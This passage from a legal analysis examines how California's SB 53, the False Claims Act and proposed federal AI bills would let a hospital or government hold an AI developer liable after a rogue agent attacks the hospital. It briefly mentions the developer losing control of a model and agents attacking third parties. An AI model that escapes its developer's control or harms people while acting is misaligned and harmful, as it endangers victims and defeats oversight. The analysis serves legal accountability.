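Under a version of the False Claims Act's rules, an engineer at the developer who saw colleagues skip the test could file a secret complaint with the attorney general before the attack. The reward on a $3 million penalty would be between $450,000 and $900,000, which may not persuade someone with valuable company stock to risk their career. The federal law triples the government's losses, but SB 53 has no equivalent because the state itself loses no money when a developer skips a test. Secrecy protects the investigation,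 but these cases often stay sealed for years, and the hospital would hear nothing about the danger in the meantime.

The engineer might already have a claim under the False Claims Act if the developer had sold the model to the government. Suppose a federal agency paid $20 million because the developer falsely certified that it had run the test. If a court treated the whole price as the agency's loss, the developer would owe $60 million plus penalties, and the engineer could receive between $9 million and $18 million. The California attorney general's exclusive power to seek SB 53's penalty wouldn't affect that suit, because the suit concerns a false claim for federal money.

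### What members of Congress have proposed

The main federal proposals don't use these designs for suits against developers. Most divide enforcement power between federal and state attorneys general, and two would make it easier for injured people to sue.

#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals sue over harm those systems cause, according to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section, AI LEAD Act* lists four kinds of claim against a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product.

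The hospital could use the first of these to argue that a safer design was available. It might also have a claim against whoever ran the agent. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer (a person or company that uses the AI system) may have to stand in for a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The bill covers harm to businesses, but the summaries describe private suits by "individuals", so the developer might dispute the hospital's right to sue in its own name.

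According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes bills, the AI LEAD Act would also treat violating a safety law as a product defect. That could settle much of the argument over using SB 53 in tort claims, if a court accepted that a law about publishing and following a framework is a product-safety law. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, so most state tort claims would survive. It gained cosponsors in 2026 but has not become law.

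#### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for discussion. Its rules for frontier developers resemble SB 53's, but the maximum penalty is $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could receive reinstatement, double back pay and compensation.

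For three years, the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. The draft expressly preserves common-law remedies, so the hospital could still sue for negligence and fraud even though California's attorney general could not enforce SB 53.

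#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the draft's four other sponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day. It does not appear to have advanced since.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix several weaknesses in SB 53's penalty section. Each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If leaving an untested model on the market counts as a continuing violation, 20 days of maximum penalties would equal the $20 million the developer saved by skipping the test. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the test. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody got hurt, so this developer might have to report the attack on the hospital.

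State attorneys general could bring the same cases after opting in, but the federal government would have priority. A state would normally have to send the federal government notice and a copy of its complaint. Once the U.S. attorney general sued, no state could start a case against the same company over the same violations, and any earlier state case would stop. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. A federal settlement for a small sum could therefore also end California's case.

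The bill's enforcement provisions give an injured person no right to sue a developer. They also make it harder to sue the licensed organizations that would assess the largest developers' safety measures. If a catastrophe happened despite such an assessment, victims could sue the assessor only for death or serious injury, not for property loss, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

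#### The Senate's duty of care

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that the bill would also let the government block the release of unsafe models and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and no bill appears to have followed.

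A statutory "duty of care" doesn't necessarily create a right to sue for negligence. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a separate draft from March 2026 that would impose a duty of care for chatbots and treat violations as unfair or deceptive acts under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which private people can't enforce. If the negotiators did the same, the hospital would have a clearer standard to cite but no new right to sue. It is unclear from the reports whether "state AI laws" includes tort claims.

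#### The CLAIM Act

Trahan released a draft of this bill in October 2026. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The hospital is one such third party. The week before, several senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability over attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

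Bills that haven't passed will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing proposals on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could still veto any that pass.

| Proposal | Who could sue a developer under it | State safety statutes | State tort claims | Status in early December 2026 |
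|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Federal and state attorneys general, and individuals | Survive unless they conflict | Mostly survive | Introduced, not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Federal and state attorneys general | Displaced for three years | Expressly preserved | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Largely displaced, with no end date | Probably survive | In committee |
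| Senate duty-of-care draft | Not reported | Overridden | Not reported | No published text |
| CLAIM Act | People and companies harmed by AI | Not reported | Not reported | Draft |

### How preemption could remove one kind of law and leave the other

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. California might argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new, since they already exist. But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets.

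It's less clear whether the hospital's tort claims would survive, because the sponsors dropped the June draft's express protection for common-law remedies. The bill restricts any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a burst heart catheter, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state's "requirements" normally include tort duties. A developer would therefore argue that a negligence judgment is a forbidden requirement.

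The hospital has the better argument. The bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. The claim over the skipped test also concerns the developer's testing of its own model, which isn't a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. A claim that the developer failed to warn customers is more vulnerable because a warning is a disclosure, though that claim would also rest on generally applicable law. California's suit against OpenAI should be able to continue for the same reason.

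Negligence per se might even be easier for the hospital to argue. California's presumption of carelessness also covers violations of federal law, and the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements included the network test, the developer could no longer object that it was being held to a standard it had written for itself.

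Congress could also limit private claims while leaving public enforcement in place. The RISE Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would give developers immunity from some claims over errors made when professionals such as doctors use AI. The text on Congress.wiki preempts state-law claims covered by that immunity but preserves claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The bill would leave California's SB 53 in place. If a doctor relied on a model's mistaken advice, California could still penalize the developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the injured patient might have no negligence claim against the developer.
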